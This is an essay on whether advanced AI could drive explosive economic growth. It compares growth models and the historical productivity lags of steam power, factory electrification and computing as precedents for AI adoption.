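Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate, which would double the economy every two to three years. In his full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, he examines whether this could happen by 2100. He starts from two facts that seem to conflict. World growth has accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 years, but output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the past 150.

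He reconciles them with a feedback loop. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. The loop broke when people in richer countries began having fewer children. Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* that in the most plausible models new ideas get harder to find, so a population that grows at a constant rate produces constant growth. Those models would lead one to expect the steady growth seen since 1880. AI could restore the loop, because an economy could turn extra output into more AI workers and researchers without waiting for children to grow up. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) builds on the same mechanism.

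David Roodman, a former colleague of Davidson's, put the long acceleration into an equation:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *y* is world output, and *s* and *B* are constants. The growth rate is constant if *B* is zero and rises with output if *B* is above zero. In his reply to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman reports a *B* of about 0.55 since 10,000 BCE. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes only about two-thirds as long. Starting from 3% growth today, successive doublings would take roughly 19, 13, 9 and 6 years, and so on. Infinitely many such doublings would take only about 61 years in total, at which point the equation gives infinite output.

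No economy can do that, and Roodman doesn't expect it to. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) uses the equation, with random shocks added, as an outside view to compare with a conventional forecast that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. In the fitted model, an explosion is almost certain, and the median year is 2047. That is about forty years earlier than the 61-year calculation gives, which suggests that the fitted curve puts today's growth well above its actual rate. The date therefore deserves less trust than Roodman's broader conclusion that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

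Davidson's forecast was much more cautious, putting at least 10% on advanced AI driving explosive growth this century. That figure is not conditional on human-level AI being developed, which in 2021 he estimated had only about a 20% chance of happening by 2100. His colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated 80%. Dividing 10% by his estimate gives at least a 50% chance of explosive growth once human-level AI exists, while dividing by hers gives at least 12.5%. A forecaster who now thinks human-level AI is nearly certain this century can't simply reuse the 10%.

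### Two transitions and poor data

Hanson's evidence includes only two changes in the growth of human economies, or three if one counts animal brains. With two past cases, a new one has a two-in-three chance of falling outside their range, so the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is far too narrow.

The data are also poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced one widely used set of population figures, for 10,000 to 400 BCE, to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Hanson himself calls the data on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*.

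Garfinkel found almost no evidence that growth had been accelerating steadily before industrialization. He thinks a one-off change fits the data at least as well, and he can name causes for such a change. In Allen's account, for example, a trade boom made English wages unusually high and coal was unusually cheap, so inventing labour-saving machines was profitable. If industrialization needed that kind of coincidence, there is no reason to expect another at any particular time.

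Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defended gradual acceleration in the comments. He argued that a model with three separate modes should fit better even if it is wrong, because it has more parameters to adjust. He also argued that it fits very badly after 1500, where the data are best. He conceded that Garfinkel was probably right that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are unreliable. A rough check in AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) puts the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on the long-run trend. Roodman's own results lean slightly the other way, since a model fitted to the years up to 1700 gives only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820.

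The objection that growth rose gradually weakens Hanson's forecast of a sudden jump, but it doesn't support a forecast of business as usual. If gradual acceleration resumed, it would also lead to explosive growth. Roodman adds that Hanson's modes would lead to explosive growth too, since each new mode would end sooner than the last. Only the view that industrialization was a one-off removes the reason to expect more acceleration, and even a one-off would show that acceleration can happen. The long-run record supports keeping a real probability of very fast growth, but it is too sparse to predict a date or a rate.

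### A new method of invention

Crafts (2021) connects the two readings by arguing that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", a phrase from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. The new method did little for productivity at the time but made technology progress faster in the long run. An essay from the Hoover Institution, based on work by the economic historian Walker Hanlon, locates that change in the rise of the engineer as a professional inventor. Growth accounting for steam can't capture this because it counts only what steam engines contributed, not the inventions that the same engineers and their successors went on to make.

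Hanson's paper contains some evidence that a small part of society grew for a long time at the rate that the whole economy would later reach. From about 1750, the number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years, when the world economy took around a century to double. The economy reached that pace only in the twentieth century. A small part like this barely affects total growth at first, since an activity that makes up 1% of output and grows by 5% a year adds only 0.05 percentage points.

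Something similar could happen with AI, but faster. Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up a tenth of output, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. The effect would be hard to see in national statistics until shortly before it became large.

The choice between the two readings therefore depends partly on how far ahead the forecast looks. A forecaster in 1800 who relied on steam engines would have been nearly right about the next thirty years but would have missed most of the growth in the century after that. Which reading suits general AI depends on how much it speeds up research, and how soon. Crafts expects AI to raise productivity sooner than steam and electricity did, because countries now spend more on research and have better capital markets. He also thinks AI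 may be the basis for a fourth industrial revolution, because it could make research more productive.

### The four quantities

Nobody counted the firms that used steam engines, so we have to measure adoption by horsepower instead. Steam supplied nearly half of Britain's power from steam, water and wind in 1830, about 60 years after Watt's patent, and nearly all of it by 1907. Installed steam horsepower reached half its 1907 level only around 1890, about 120 years after the patent. Counting from Newcomen's first engine in 1712 would add 57 years to both of these lags and to the productivity lag.

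Hanson's simpler model gives the nearest thing to a halfway point for the change in the growth rate, with faster growth taking over in 1730 and the 15-year mode becoming the largest part of the economy in 1903. The additions to growth in that column overstate the gain in output per hour because they are for total output, which includes population growth. The last column uses Hanson's steps without adjustment, including his estimate that a transition as gradual as the industrial one would bring yearly doubling within three years of the first noticeable change.

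| Quantity | Steam in Britain | Change in world growth rate, as it happened | The same change, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to half of eventual users | 60 to 120 | About 170 | A few years |
| Productivity lag | 60 to 80 years | Unclear, since no single invention started it | Unclear, then about three years from the first visible rise to yearly doubling |
| Peak addition to yearly growth | 0.38 points | 3 to 4.6 points | From 14 points (doubling every four years) to doubling every week or two |
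| Share forced to adjust | No national figure; heaviest in textiles, mining and metals | Nearly everyone, over about two centuries | Nearly everyone |

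## What electrification predicts

Electrification predicts a long wait and then a burst of growth. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in New York in 1882, but American factories gained little from it for almost forty years. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) traces much of that jump to electric motors.

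Economists who expect AI to raise growth slowly often cite this history. Whether it supports them depends on what caused the delay, because some of the causes have no clear counterpart in software.

### From shafts to wires

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned the shafts and belts that drove every machine. Owners built multi-story factories around the engine, with walls strong enough to hold the overhead shafts. History News Network notes that all the belts had to run at the same speed. To change anything in one department, the owner had to stop the whole plant.

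The simplest way to use electricity was to replace the steam engine with one big motor and keep the shafts. That saved some fuel but left the building and the work unchanged. Many owners later switched to group drive, dividing the shafts into sections and giving each section its own motor to drive a group of related machines. Under the next system, unit drive, every machine had its own motor.

Unit drive produced most of the gains, and only a small part of them came from saving energy. Because power now came through a wire, a machine could stand anywhere. Firms could build single-storey plants and arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved faster and no longer doubled back. Buildings could be lighter without the overhead shafts, and one department could close for changes while the others kept working. Factories therefore needed less capital per unit of output. David and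 Wright found that the ratio of capital to output fell in 15 of 17 major industry groups in the 1920s, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909.

Factories took decades to switch to electric power. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, treat the line that carried power from Niagara Falls in 1896 as the first usable product of the electrical era, 14 years after Edison's first power station. Electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power in 1904, eight years after the Niagara line. Their share passed half in 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929.

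One reason for the delay was the price of electricity, which fell substantially in real terms only after 1914–17, when large central power stations overtook factories' own generators. Central stations gained ground partly because utilities had largely escaped regulation by city and town governments, which helped them raise money and build regional networks.

The other reason was that the old factories still worked. Suppose a steam-driven mill costs $100,000 a year to run and a new electric plant would cost $80,000, but paying for the new building would add $30,000 a year. The owner saves money by keeping the old mill until it wears out. Owners in this position often added a few motors to their existing machinery, which gave them little of the benefit of electrification. Many firms did not build new plants until the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good.

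David used this history in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. He and Wright later warned against reading too much into the comparison. They argued that the dynamo shows that disappointment in a technology can be premature, but it cannot show that a productivity surge will come or how quickly the technology will spread, because those depend on private and public decisions that nobody has made yet.

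### How much electricity added to growth

Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, applied growth accounting to electricity in the United States. His estimates, in percentage points of growth a year, divide into four parts:

| Source of growth | 1899–1929 | 1919–1929 |
|---|---|---|
| More equipment in power companies | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| More electrical equipment in factories | 0.09 | 0.05 |
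| Higher productivity in making power and electrical machinery | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Spillovers from unit drive | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.56 | 0.98 |

The total for the 1920s is almost half of that decade's growth in American output per person. Together, the two columns imply that electricity added only about 0.35 percentage points a year between 1899 and 1919.

Spillovers here are the gains that manufacturers got from redesigning their factories. Crafts estimated them using David and Wright's comparison of industries, which found that productivity accelerated more in industries that adopted unit drive more widely. The comparison implied that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in manufacturing. Manufacturing was roughly 30% of the economy, so this added about 0.7 points to growth in the whole economy. Crafts assumed no spillovers before 1919 and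 none outside manufacturing, so the estimate leaves out any gains from reorganizing offices.

Without the spillovers, electricity added about 0.3 points a year even in the 1920s. Steam added a similar amount in Britain. Crafts puts it at 0.26 points for 1830–60 in the same paper and at 0.38 points for 1850–70 in his later estimates, also without spillovers. The claim that electricity was the more powerful technology therefore depends almost entirely on one statistical comparison between industries. Industries that adopted unit drive quickly may also have had better managers, in which case the comparison attributes to electricity some productivity growth that better management caused.

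David and Wright attribute the exceptional growth of the 1920s to the new factories coinciding with a change in the labor market, not to motors alone. In the decade before 1914, more than a million immigrants a year arrived in the United States. The war stopped this flow, and legislation in the 1920s kept most immigrants out. After 1920, the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to general prices, was 50% to 70% higher than ten years before. Employers responded by raising hiring standards and trying to keep their workers longer.

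Later data further weaken the case for spillovers. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) re-estimated American productivity between 1899 and 1941. They covered about 80% of the private economy, compared with 50% in the older figures that Crafts and David had used, and allowed more fully for workers' rising education. They rejected the claim that spillovers from electricity drove productivity growth, and instead credited an American system in which better firms could readily displace worse ones. This finding undercuts the largest item in Crafts's own estimate. The newer work deserves more weight, so a forecaster who uses electricity as a precedent should treat 0.98 points as the top of the range.

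### How evenly the gains and job changes spread

In both accounts, the gains were broad. David and Wright borrow the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth that rises everywhere at once, like yeast, and growth that springs up in scattered places, like mushrooms. American manufacturing in the 1920s fit the yeast pattern, with productivity growth accelerating in 13 of 14 major industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had already grown very fast in the previous decade. Bakker and colleagues found broad growth across 38 sectors of the economy, with unglamorous ones such as construction, farming and food at times contributing substantially.

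David and Wright attribute the broad productivity growth of the 1920s to a common cause, electricity. But Bakker and colleagues find that the clusters of "great inventions" that the economist Robert Gordon credits for the era's growth, including electricity, accounted for just under 40% of total factor productivity growth between 1899 and 1941. If they are right, broad growth in the 1920s is weak evidence that a single technology can raise productivity in every industry.

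Productivity gains were also much larger in some sectors than in others. During the 1920s, total factor productivity rose by about 76% in manufacturing and 14% in farming. Electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after it reached the cities, according to a report by Anthropic (2025) on the use of its own AI models.

The evidence on jobs is thinner. Employers in electrified plants increasingly wanted workers who could read, follow instructions and adapt to new routines, and came to favour high school graduates. Esposito and Zhang report that 9.7% of American labour in 1940 was in job titles added to the census catalogue during the 1930s. In 1950, 26.7% was in titles added during the 1940s, though part of that increase came from a reorganization of the catalogue. These figures include new jobs of every kind, and they don't measure how many workers lost jobs to electric motors.

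### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made electrification central to the debate over AI with their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Like Sarma and colleagues, they separate what a laboratory can do from what reaches the economy, and they divide each into two steps. Researchers develop new methods, and companies turn them into reliable products. Then individuals learn to use the products, and organizations and laws change to make the most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last two steps to be slow however fast the first two are.

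The history of electricity fits this description well. Factories could buy practical generators and motors by 1900, but the large gains came only after firms had changed their buildings, management and hiring. In his World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses the electrified factory as an analogy for organizational change and expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". The argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that a disappointing new model should not make people more sympathetic to their view, or a breakthrough less sympathetic.

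Critics have objected to the choice of reference class. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The logic is fair, since many kinds of change begin slowly, including some that later become very fast, such as industrial economic growth. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, adds that people could turn to brain work when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what they would turn to when machines do the brain work too.

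That objection is more about the size of the effects than their timing. A technology that replaces most mental work could raise output far more than electric motors did and still take decades to spread. Two other objections are directly about speed.

### Networks that already exist

People can adopt AI without first building an equivalent of power stations and wiring. Anthropic attributes AI's fast adoption to three things: it is useful for many tasks, it runs on existing digital infrastructure, and people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. A factory owner who wanted electric power in 1900 often had to generate it on the premises, whereas an office manager today can buy access to a new model on the day it comes out and use it on the firm's existing computers.

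Narayanan and Kapoor answer this in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that giving people access to a technology is only one step in its diffusion, and that removing this step has probably sped up diffusion only slightly. They think diffusion feels much faster because people must now decide at once whether to use each new capability. In the 1990s, people who wanted the Internet at home had to wait for computers to become cheaper, and many learned to use it at work or with friends in the meantime.

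Their main example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. According to the same guide, use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing automatically between ordinary and thinking models. The barrier in this case was a menu that users ignored, and OpenAI removed it with one product update, whereas no single change could have removed the shafts from thousands of factories.

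A better example for their side is a randomized trial cited in Sarma and colleagues' review of general AI forecasts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial with experienced software developers in 2025. Those who used AI tools took 19% longer to finish their tasks, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools were far weaker than general AI, so the trial provides little evidence about how long the problem will last. It does show that access to a technology does not guarantee productivity gains, as was also true for factory owners who attached motors to their old shafts.

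### AI that helps to install itself

Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI system might be able to help a manager redesign a factory. Sarma and colleagues set out the argument that such systems could adapt to each organization, learn on the job and solve the problems that slow their own deployment. They could, for example, write the software that connects them to a firm's old databases, or work out which steps in a procedure are no longer needed. Competition between firms and between countries would add pressure to adopt them. On this view, the history of slower technologies may not apply to AI.

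Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so a better design cannot remove them. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the consequences of not modernizing it have become obvious. They also think most of the easy gains have already come from earlier technologies, so the parts of a job that AI speeds up are often not the ones that hold up the rest. In legal services and some other fields, they expect competitors to use the added speed against each other. For example, neither side in a lawsuit gains much if both can write twice as many documents.

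The disagreement depends on what kind of delay firms will face. Some of what slowed electrification was mental work, such as finding the best place for each machine, and general AI could do much of the equivalent work in an office. But even with a perfect plan, an engineer in 1905 would have faced expensive electricity and an owner whose existing mill still worked. Sarma and colleagues list regulatory approval, legal liability and opposition from workers or the public as present-day counterparts. A hospital with an excellent plan for using AI still needs permission to carry it out and someone to take responsibility for mistakes.

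General AI would therefore probably shorten the lag, and by more in lightly regulated office work than in medicine or transport. Nobody can measure the reduction until such systems exist. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar view and note that current adoption and productivity figures are consistent with both positions. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

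### The four quantities

The table shows the lag from both Edison's first sales in 1882 and the Niagara line, since the two starting dates give quite different results. Adoption here means the share of factory power that came from electric motors, because that is the measure with good figures.

| Quantity | Electricity in American factories |
|---|---|
| Years to half of eventual users | About 37 from 1882, or 23 from 1896 |
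| Productivity lag | 37 to 40 years from 1882, or 23 to 26 from 1896 |
| Peak addition to yearly growth | 0.98 points with spillovers, about 0.3 without |
| Share forced to adjust | No national figure; faster productivity growth in 13 of 14 manufacturing groups |

The lag had a physical part and an organizational part, which overlapped, so any division between them is rough. The physical part took up most of the years before about 1917 and involved making electricity transmissible over long distances, building large power stations, and waiting for old mills to wear out. The organizational part, learning to reorganize factories, is harder to date. One reasonable starting point is Henry Ford's Highland Park plant, where the moving assembly line came into full operation just before the First World War. Ford let other manufacturers study his methods, which spread widely during the 1920s. Counting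 from 1914, this part took between 5 years (to when productivity growth picked up) and 15 years (to when nearly 80% of factory power was electric). It may have taken longer, because factories had been experimenting with group drive well before Highland Park.

Britain provides a partial check. It was slow to build large regional networks, but Parliament set up a Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright attribute this speed to Britain's being a follower that could copy a mature technology without repeating the pioneers' mistakes. Japan also electrified quickly after a short period of steam power.

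But British manufacturers didn't match the American gains. Their total factor productivity grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before the war, compared with more than 5% a year for American manufacturers in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience of paying high wages and reorganizing work around them, and that American high schools supplied more of the workers the new plants needed. Britain copied the equipment in little more than a decade, but without acquiring the management and schooling that made it so productive in the United States.

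Only the organizational part of electrification's delay clearly applies to software. If general AI went on sale in 2030 and firms needed 5 to 15 years to reorganize around it, the rise in productivity would appear between 2035 and 2045, instead of around 2070 with the full forty-year lag. The shorter range fits work that people already do on computers. Where general AI needs robots, new buildings or much more electricity, some of the physical delay applies too, and the longer lag is a better guide.

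## What computing predicts

American companies began using electronic computers in the early 1950s, but growth in output per hour did not speed up until about 1995. It then roughly doubled, to about 3% a year, and dropped back to its old rate after 2004. If general AI follows the same pattern, growth in output per hour would speed up after a delay of up to about forty years, stay much faster for about a decade, and then return to its old rate.

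Computing also offers a rare test of forecasting by precedent. In 1990, before anyone knew the outcome, the economic historian Paul David used the electrification of factories to argue that the gains from computers were delayed rather than absent.

### The Solow paradox

Early business computers were large machines run by specialists, and between 1959 and 1973 they added less than 0.1 percentage points a year to American growth. By the 1980s personal computers were on ordinary desks, yet productivity was growing much more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox.

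Triplett (1998) collected the explanations proposed at the time. Some thought computers were less productive than their admirers believed, and pointed to failed projects. Others thought that benefits such as convenience did not appear in the statistics. Still others expected the gains to appear after a long lag, as they had with electricity.

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, found some truth in all three explanations, but showed that bad measurement could not explain much of the slowdown. Industries whose output is hard to measure, such as finance, had grown as a share of the economy, but even under extreme assumptions about errors in their prices, that shift accounted for only about 12% of the fall in labour productivity growth after the mid-1960s.

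David also blamed the design of the personal computer. In the 1970s firms had begun buying machines built for one job, such as word processing. Personal computers replaced these machines in the 1980s because they were more flexible, but users had to adapt them to each task and keep learning new software features. Many companies used their new computers as terminals for the old mainframe, which left the work organized as before. David compared these companies to the factory owners who attached electric motors to their old shafts.

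### How much computers added to growth

Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, stand by their 1994 conclusion that there was no puzzle because people had expected too much of computers. In the early 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year but earned only 1.4% of business income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of about a quarter of a percentage point to annual output growth.

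Even 1.4% is high relative to the value of the machines, because computers lose value quickly. Oliner and Sichel calculate that in 1997 a personal computer had to earn about 68% of its value each year: 30% for depreciation, 34% for the falling price of computers, and 4% as a net return.

In the second half of the 1990s, companies bought far more equipment, and growth in output per hour rose from about 1.6% to nearly 2.7% a year. Oliner and Sichel credited information technology with about two-thirds of the increase. They attributed almost half a percentage point to firms using more hardware, software and communication equipment, and another quarter of a point to more efficient production of computers and their chips. A breakdown of their results by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2001) puts the production gains higher, at 0.37 points, which would raise information technology's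 share to about four-fifths.

Other economists' estimates of what hardware alone added in the late 1990s varied widely, from below zero to more than 0.8 percentage points a year. The estimates depended largely on how the economists valued ageing machines, how broadly they defined output, and whether they subtracted losses from the disruption that new computers caused. Robert Gordon, a prominent sceptic, first argued that better production of computers explained the whole acceleration and that using computers had added nothing to it. In *Does the ‘New Economy’ Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000), he also attributed some of the acceleration to computer investment in the rest of the economy.

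*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) covers the whole episode. The table regroups its figures, in percentage points a year, for American businesses outside farming.

| Source of growth | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using information technology | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Producing it more efficiently | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Total factor productivity in other industries | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
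| Everything else | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

Growth rose by 1.5 points in 1995, and information technology directly accounts for about half of that. The other half came from total factor productivity in industries that do not make computers. Some of this was probably a spillover from firms reorganizing around their computers. Crafts notes that the gains of the late 1990s came mostly in industries that used the technology heavily, but that nobody had measured the spillover. The peak contribution is 1.50 points a year without spillovers. It would be about 2.3 points if computers caused all of the acceleration in industries that do not make them, but that is surely too high.

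When the boom ended, growth returned to exactly its earlier rate, but nine years of faster growth had left output per hour about 14% higher than it would have been at that rate. Baily and colleagues list the computer as a general purpose technology, like the dynamo, but this boom was more like their example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only temporarily.

### A large contribution that nobody noticed

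Crafts used the same method to calculate how much computers, steam and electricity each added to growth. Information technology added 0.69 points a year to American growth from 1974 to 1990, 0.79 from 1991 to 1995, and 1.86 from 1996 to 2000. His totals for steam and electricity were lower, at 0.26 and 0.56 points. While economists were puzzling over Solow's remark, computers were already adding more to growth than steam had, and at least as much as electricity. Crafts concludes that the true paradox is why economists expected a larger effect sooner.

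Part of computing's advantage over electricity comes from better statistics. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a faster machine at the same price counts as a price cut. No such adjustment exists for steam engines or electric motors. British statisticians did not adjust computer prices, and in their figures prices fell 7 to 9 points a year more slowly than in American figures. Crafts estimates that without the adjustment, computing's contribution before 1995 would have been nearly 0.2 points lower, making it about the same as electricity's.

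The productivity lag has a weakness as a measure. Computers added about three-quarters of a percentage point a year to growth for two decades before 1995, but overall growth stayed low because its other sources were weak. A forecaster who watches only overall growth could miss a sizeable contribution from AI in the same way.

### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) give another reason why gains can look late. A firm that adopts a new technology has to buy equipment, redesign its procedures, train its staff and develop managers who understand the new system. National statistics count the equipment as investment but miss most of the rest. Productivity therefore looks lower than it is while firms are reorganizing. Later, when the reorganization pays off, productivity growth looks higher than it is. Plotted over time, the error is shaped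 like a J.

Suppose that 100 workers make 100 units of goods a year. In the second year, ten of them stop making goods and spend the year redesigning the work around new computers. In the third year everyone goes back to making goods, and the new procedures let them make 102 units. If the redesign is worth the ten units that it cost, the figures are:

| Year | Goods made | Value of redesign work | Measured output per worker | True output per worker |
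|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 102 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Official figures would show productivity falling by 10% and then jumping by 13%, when it really stayed level and then rose by 2%. The two extra units behind that 2% are the return on an investment of ten, like the extra output from a new machine. Because the investment never appeared in the accounts, statisticians would credit the return to total factor productivity. Once firms reorganize at a steady rate, the errors cancel out.

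In 1999 the economist Michael Kiley made an earlier, stronger version of this argument. He estimated that installing computers disrupted firms so much that computers had reduced growth since the mid-1970s, and would add to it only when the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel objected that these costs would not fall away as Kiley assumed, because computers require staff training, support and upkeep even when they are no longer new.

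Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock market valuations to measure the hidden investment. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets would cost to replace, they treat part of the difference as unrecorded investment. This overstates the investment if investors are too optimistic about technology companies. With this correction, they estimate that American total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017.

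These figures give little support to the hope that a surge follows automatically. The gap between official and true productivity widened for thirteen years, whereas it would have shrunk if firms had mostly moved on to enjoying the benefits. Official figures therefore understated growth by about 0.3 points a year, which is about a quarter of the slowdown in total factor productivity growth that Byrne and colleagues found after 2004. The real share is probably smaller, because official figures had also understated growth before 2004.

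### Scoring David's forecast

David stressed in *Computer and Dynamo*, the longer version of his 1990 argument, that the link between computers and productivity had to be viewed over a long time frame and that the course of the change was not fixed in advance. Ten years later, he said he had claimed only that it was too soon to be disappointed. He was right about that. Productivity growth doubled about five years after he wrote, and the people who had dismissed computers as oversold were wrong.

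The claim was also easy to satisfy. It specified no date or size, so no single year of slow growth could have refuted it.

A stricter test is to use electricity as a timetable for computers, though David himself warned against this. He calculated that by the late 1980s the American economy was about as computerized as its factories had been electrified at the start of the twentieth century. Factory productivity took off in 1919, so on the same schedule the computer boom would have begun around 2007. It actually began about twelve years earlier and was over by then. The two booms were closer in length, with the factory boom lasting ten years and the computer boom nine.

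One likely reason for the earlier start is that computers became cheap sooner. David resisted this objection, noting that the price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year from 1987 to 1993, much like the 7% a year for electricity over the first half of the twentieth century. But by his own figures, electricity prices fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, an equally early stage of electrification. They then fell by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920.

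It is also unclear whether the gains David predicted came from reorganizing work, as he expected. About half of the acceleration came directly from using more information technology and producing it more efficiently, which fits Oliner and Sichel's simpler explanation that computers had been too small a part of the economy to matter much. The productivity gains in other industries fit David's explanation better, but nobody can firmly trace them to computers.

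Even people looking for the productivity boom were slow to recognize it. In 1999 David and Wright listed supermarket scanners, network servers and the Internet among the signs that productivity growth would speed up, but Byrne and colleagues date the start of the boom to 1995.

### The second surge

When productivity growth slowed again after 2004, electricity was still the most popular precedent. In *Will history repeat itself?* (2013), the economist Chad Syverson pointed out that productivity growth had also slowed at roughly the same stage of electrification before picking up. Byrne and colleagues were more cautious, with a baseline forecast of about 1.8% a year, but they thought about 2.5% was possible if faster progress in computing prompted more innovation in other industries.

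No second surge came in the following decade. Syverson (2022), in the slides *The Productivity J-Curve*, describes rich countries as more than 15 years into a slowdown and reports that productivity growth had fallen after 2004 in 27 of the 32 countries he counted. In 2025 Baily and colleagues still called productivity growth modest. Byrne and colleagues' baseline, which relied more on growth accounting than on analogy, looks more accurate.

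Using electricity to predict the course of computing has therefore succeeded once, on a vague question, and failed once, at least so far. Syverson's comparison also had no deadline, so someone could still claim it as a success if productivity growth rises in the late 2020s. But the same rise would be expected if AI were a separate technology with its own boom, and productivity statistics alone could not distinguish between the two explanations.

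### Will AI repeat the late 1990s?

The comparison with the 1990s matters to central banks because fast productivity growth lets an economy expand faster without inflation. In July 1996 the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that computers and telecommunications had fundamentally changed the American economy, perhaps in a "once-in-a-century" event. David reports that for several years Greenspan was publicly optimistic that rapid growth could continue without causing inflation. The economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt replied in 1997 that the country might face a long transition in which the growing pains changed but did not go away. Greenspan was right about the next eight years, although growth then slowed, as Blinder and Quandt might have expected.

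Baily and colleagues describe a similar split over generative AI. Optimists (they cite Ray Kurzweil) see the potential for a boom comparable to that of the late 1990s and early 2000s. More cautious observers (they cite Narayanan and Kapoor) think people overstate what the systems can do. Baily and colleagues think it is too early to adopt either view with confidence.

In experiments, call centre workers became 14% more productive with an AI assistant and programmers finished a task about 56% faster. But in a McKinsey survey, more than 80% of companies using generative AI reported no tangible effect on company-wide profits. Many respondents, most of them large corporations, credited AI with lower costs in some parts of the business.

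Baily and colleagues' strongest argument against another boom is that machine learning, cloud computing and smartphones have all matured without producing one. In the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy expects AI to raise productivity sooner than steam or electricity did, because computing did, but without the spectacular growth that some enthusiasts project.

Information technology added an average of about 0.9 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth between 1974 and 2012. Forecasts based on the late 1990s boom draw on the best nine years of that period, when the average was 1.5 points. A forecaster who expects AI to resemble computing should start from the lower figure unless there is a specific reason to expect the higher one.

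### The four quantities

Adoption is the hardest quantity to fill in. David's closest measure is computers' share of the services that American businesses got from all their equipment. This share rose from 0.56% in 1979 to 18.4% in 1992, and he extrapolated it to a little under 38% by 1997. Because it was still rising in 1997, adoption reached its halfway point in 1992 at the earliest.

| Quantity | Computing in the United States |
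|---|---|
| Years to half of eventual users | At least 41 from the first business computers (1951), or 21 from the microprocessor (1971) |
| Productivity lag | 44 years from 1951, 24 from 1971, or 14 from the IBM personal computer (1981) |
| Peak addition to yearly growth | 1.50 points, or up to about 2.3 with spillovers |
| Share forced to adjust | No national figure; gains strongest in industries that made computers or used them heavily |

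Computing's gains look narrower than electrification's. David and Wright contrast the widespread gains of the 1920s with those of the 1970s and 1980s, which were scattered across a few industries.

The lag again depends on the starting event. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the three lags put a visible rise in productivity growth in 2066, 2046 or 2036. The personal computer is arguably the closest match, because it was the first computer that ordinary office workers could use themselves, and ChatGPT played a similar part for AI. But the 14-year lag leaves out three decades of work on business computing before 1981, so it is better to treat 2036 as the early end of the range than as the most likely date.

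## What offshoring and import competition predict

Firms benefited from steam engines, electric motors and computers only after they had bought equipment and reorganized around it. Offshoring avoids the need for much of that. A bank that moves its data entry to Manila keeps its forms and deadlines, and pays someone else less to do the same work. If general AI resembles a new supply of cheap remote workers more than a new machine, it could replace people much sooner than the history of electric motors suggests.

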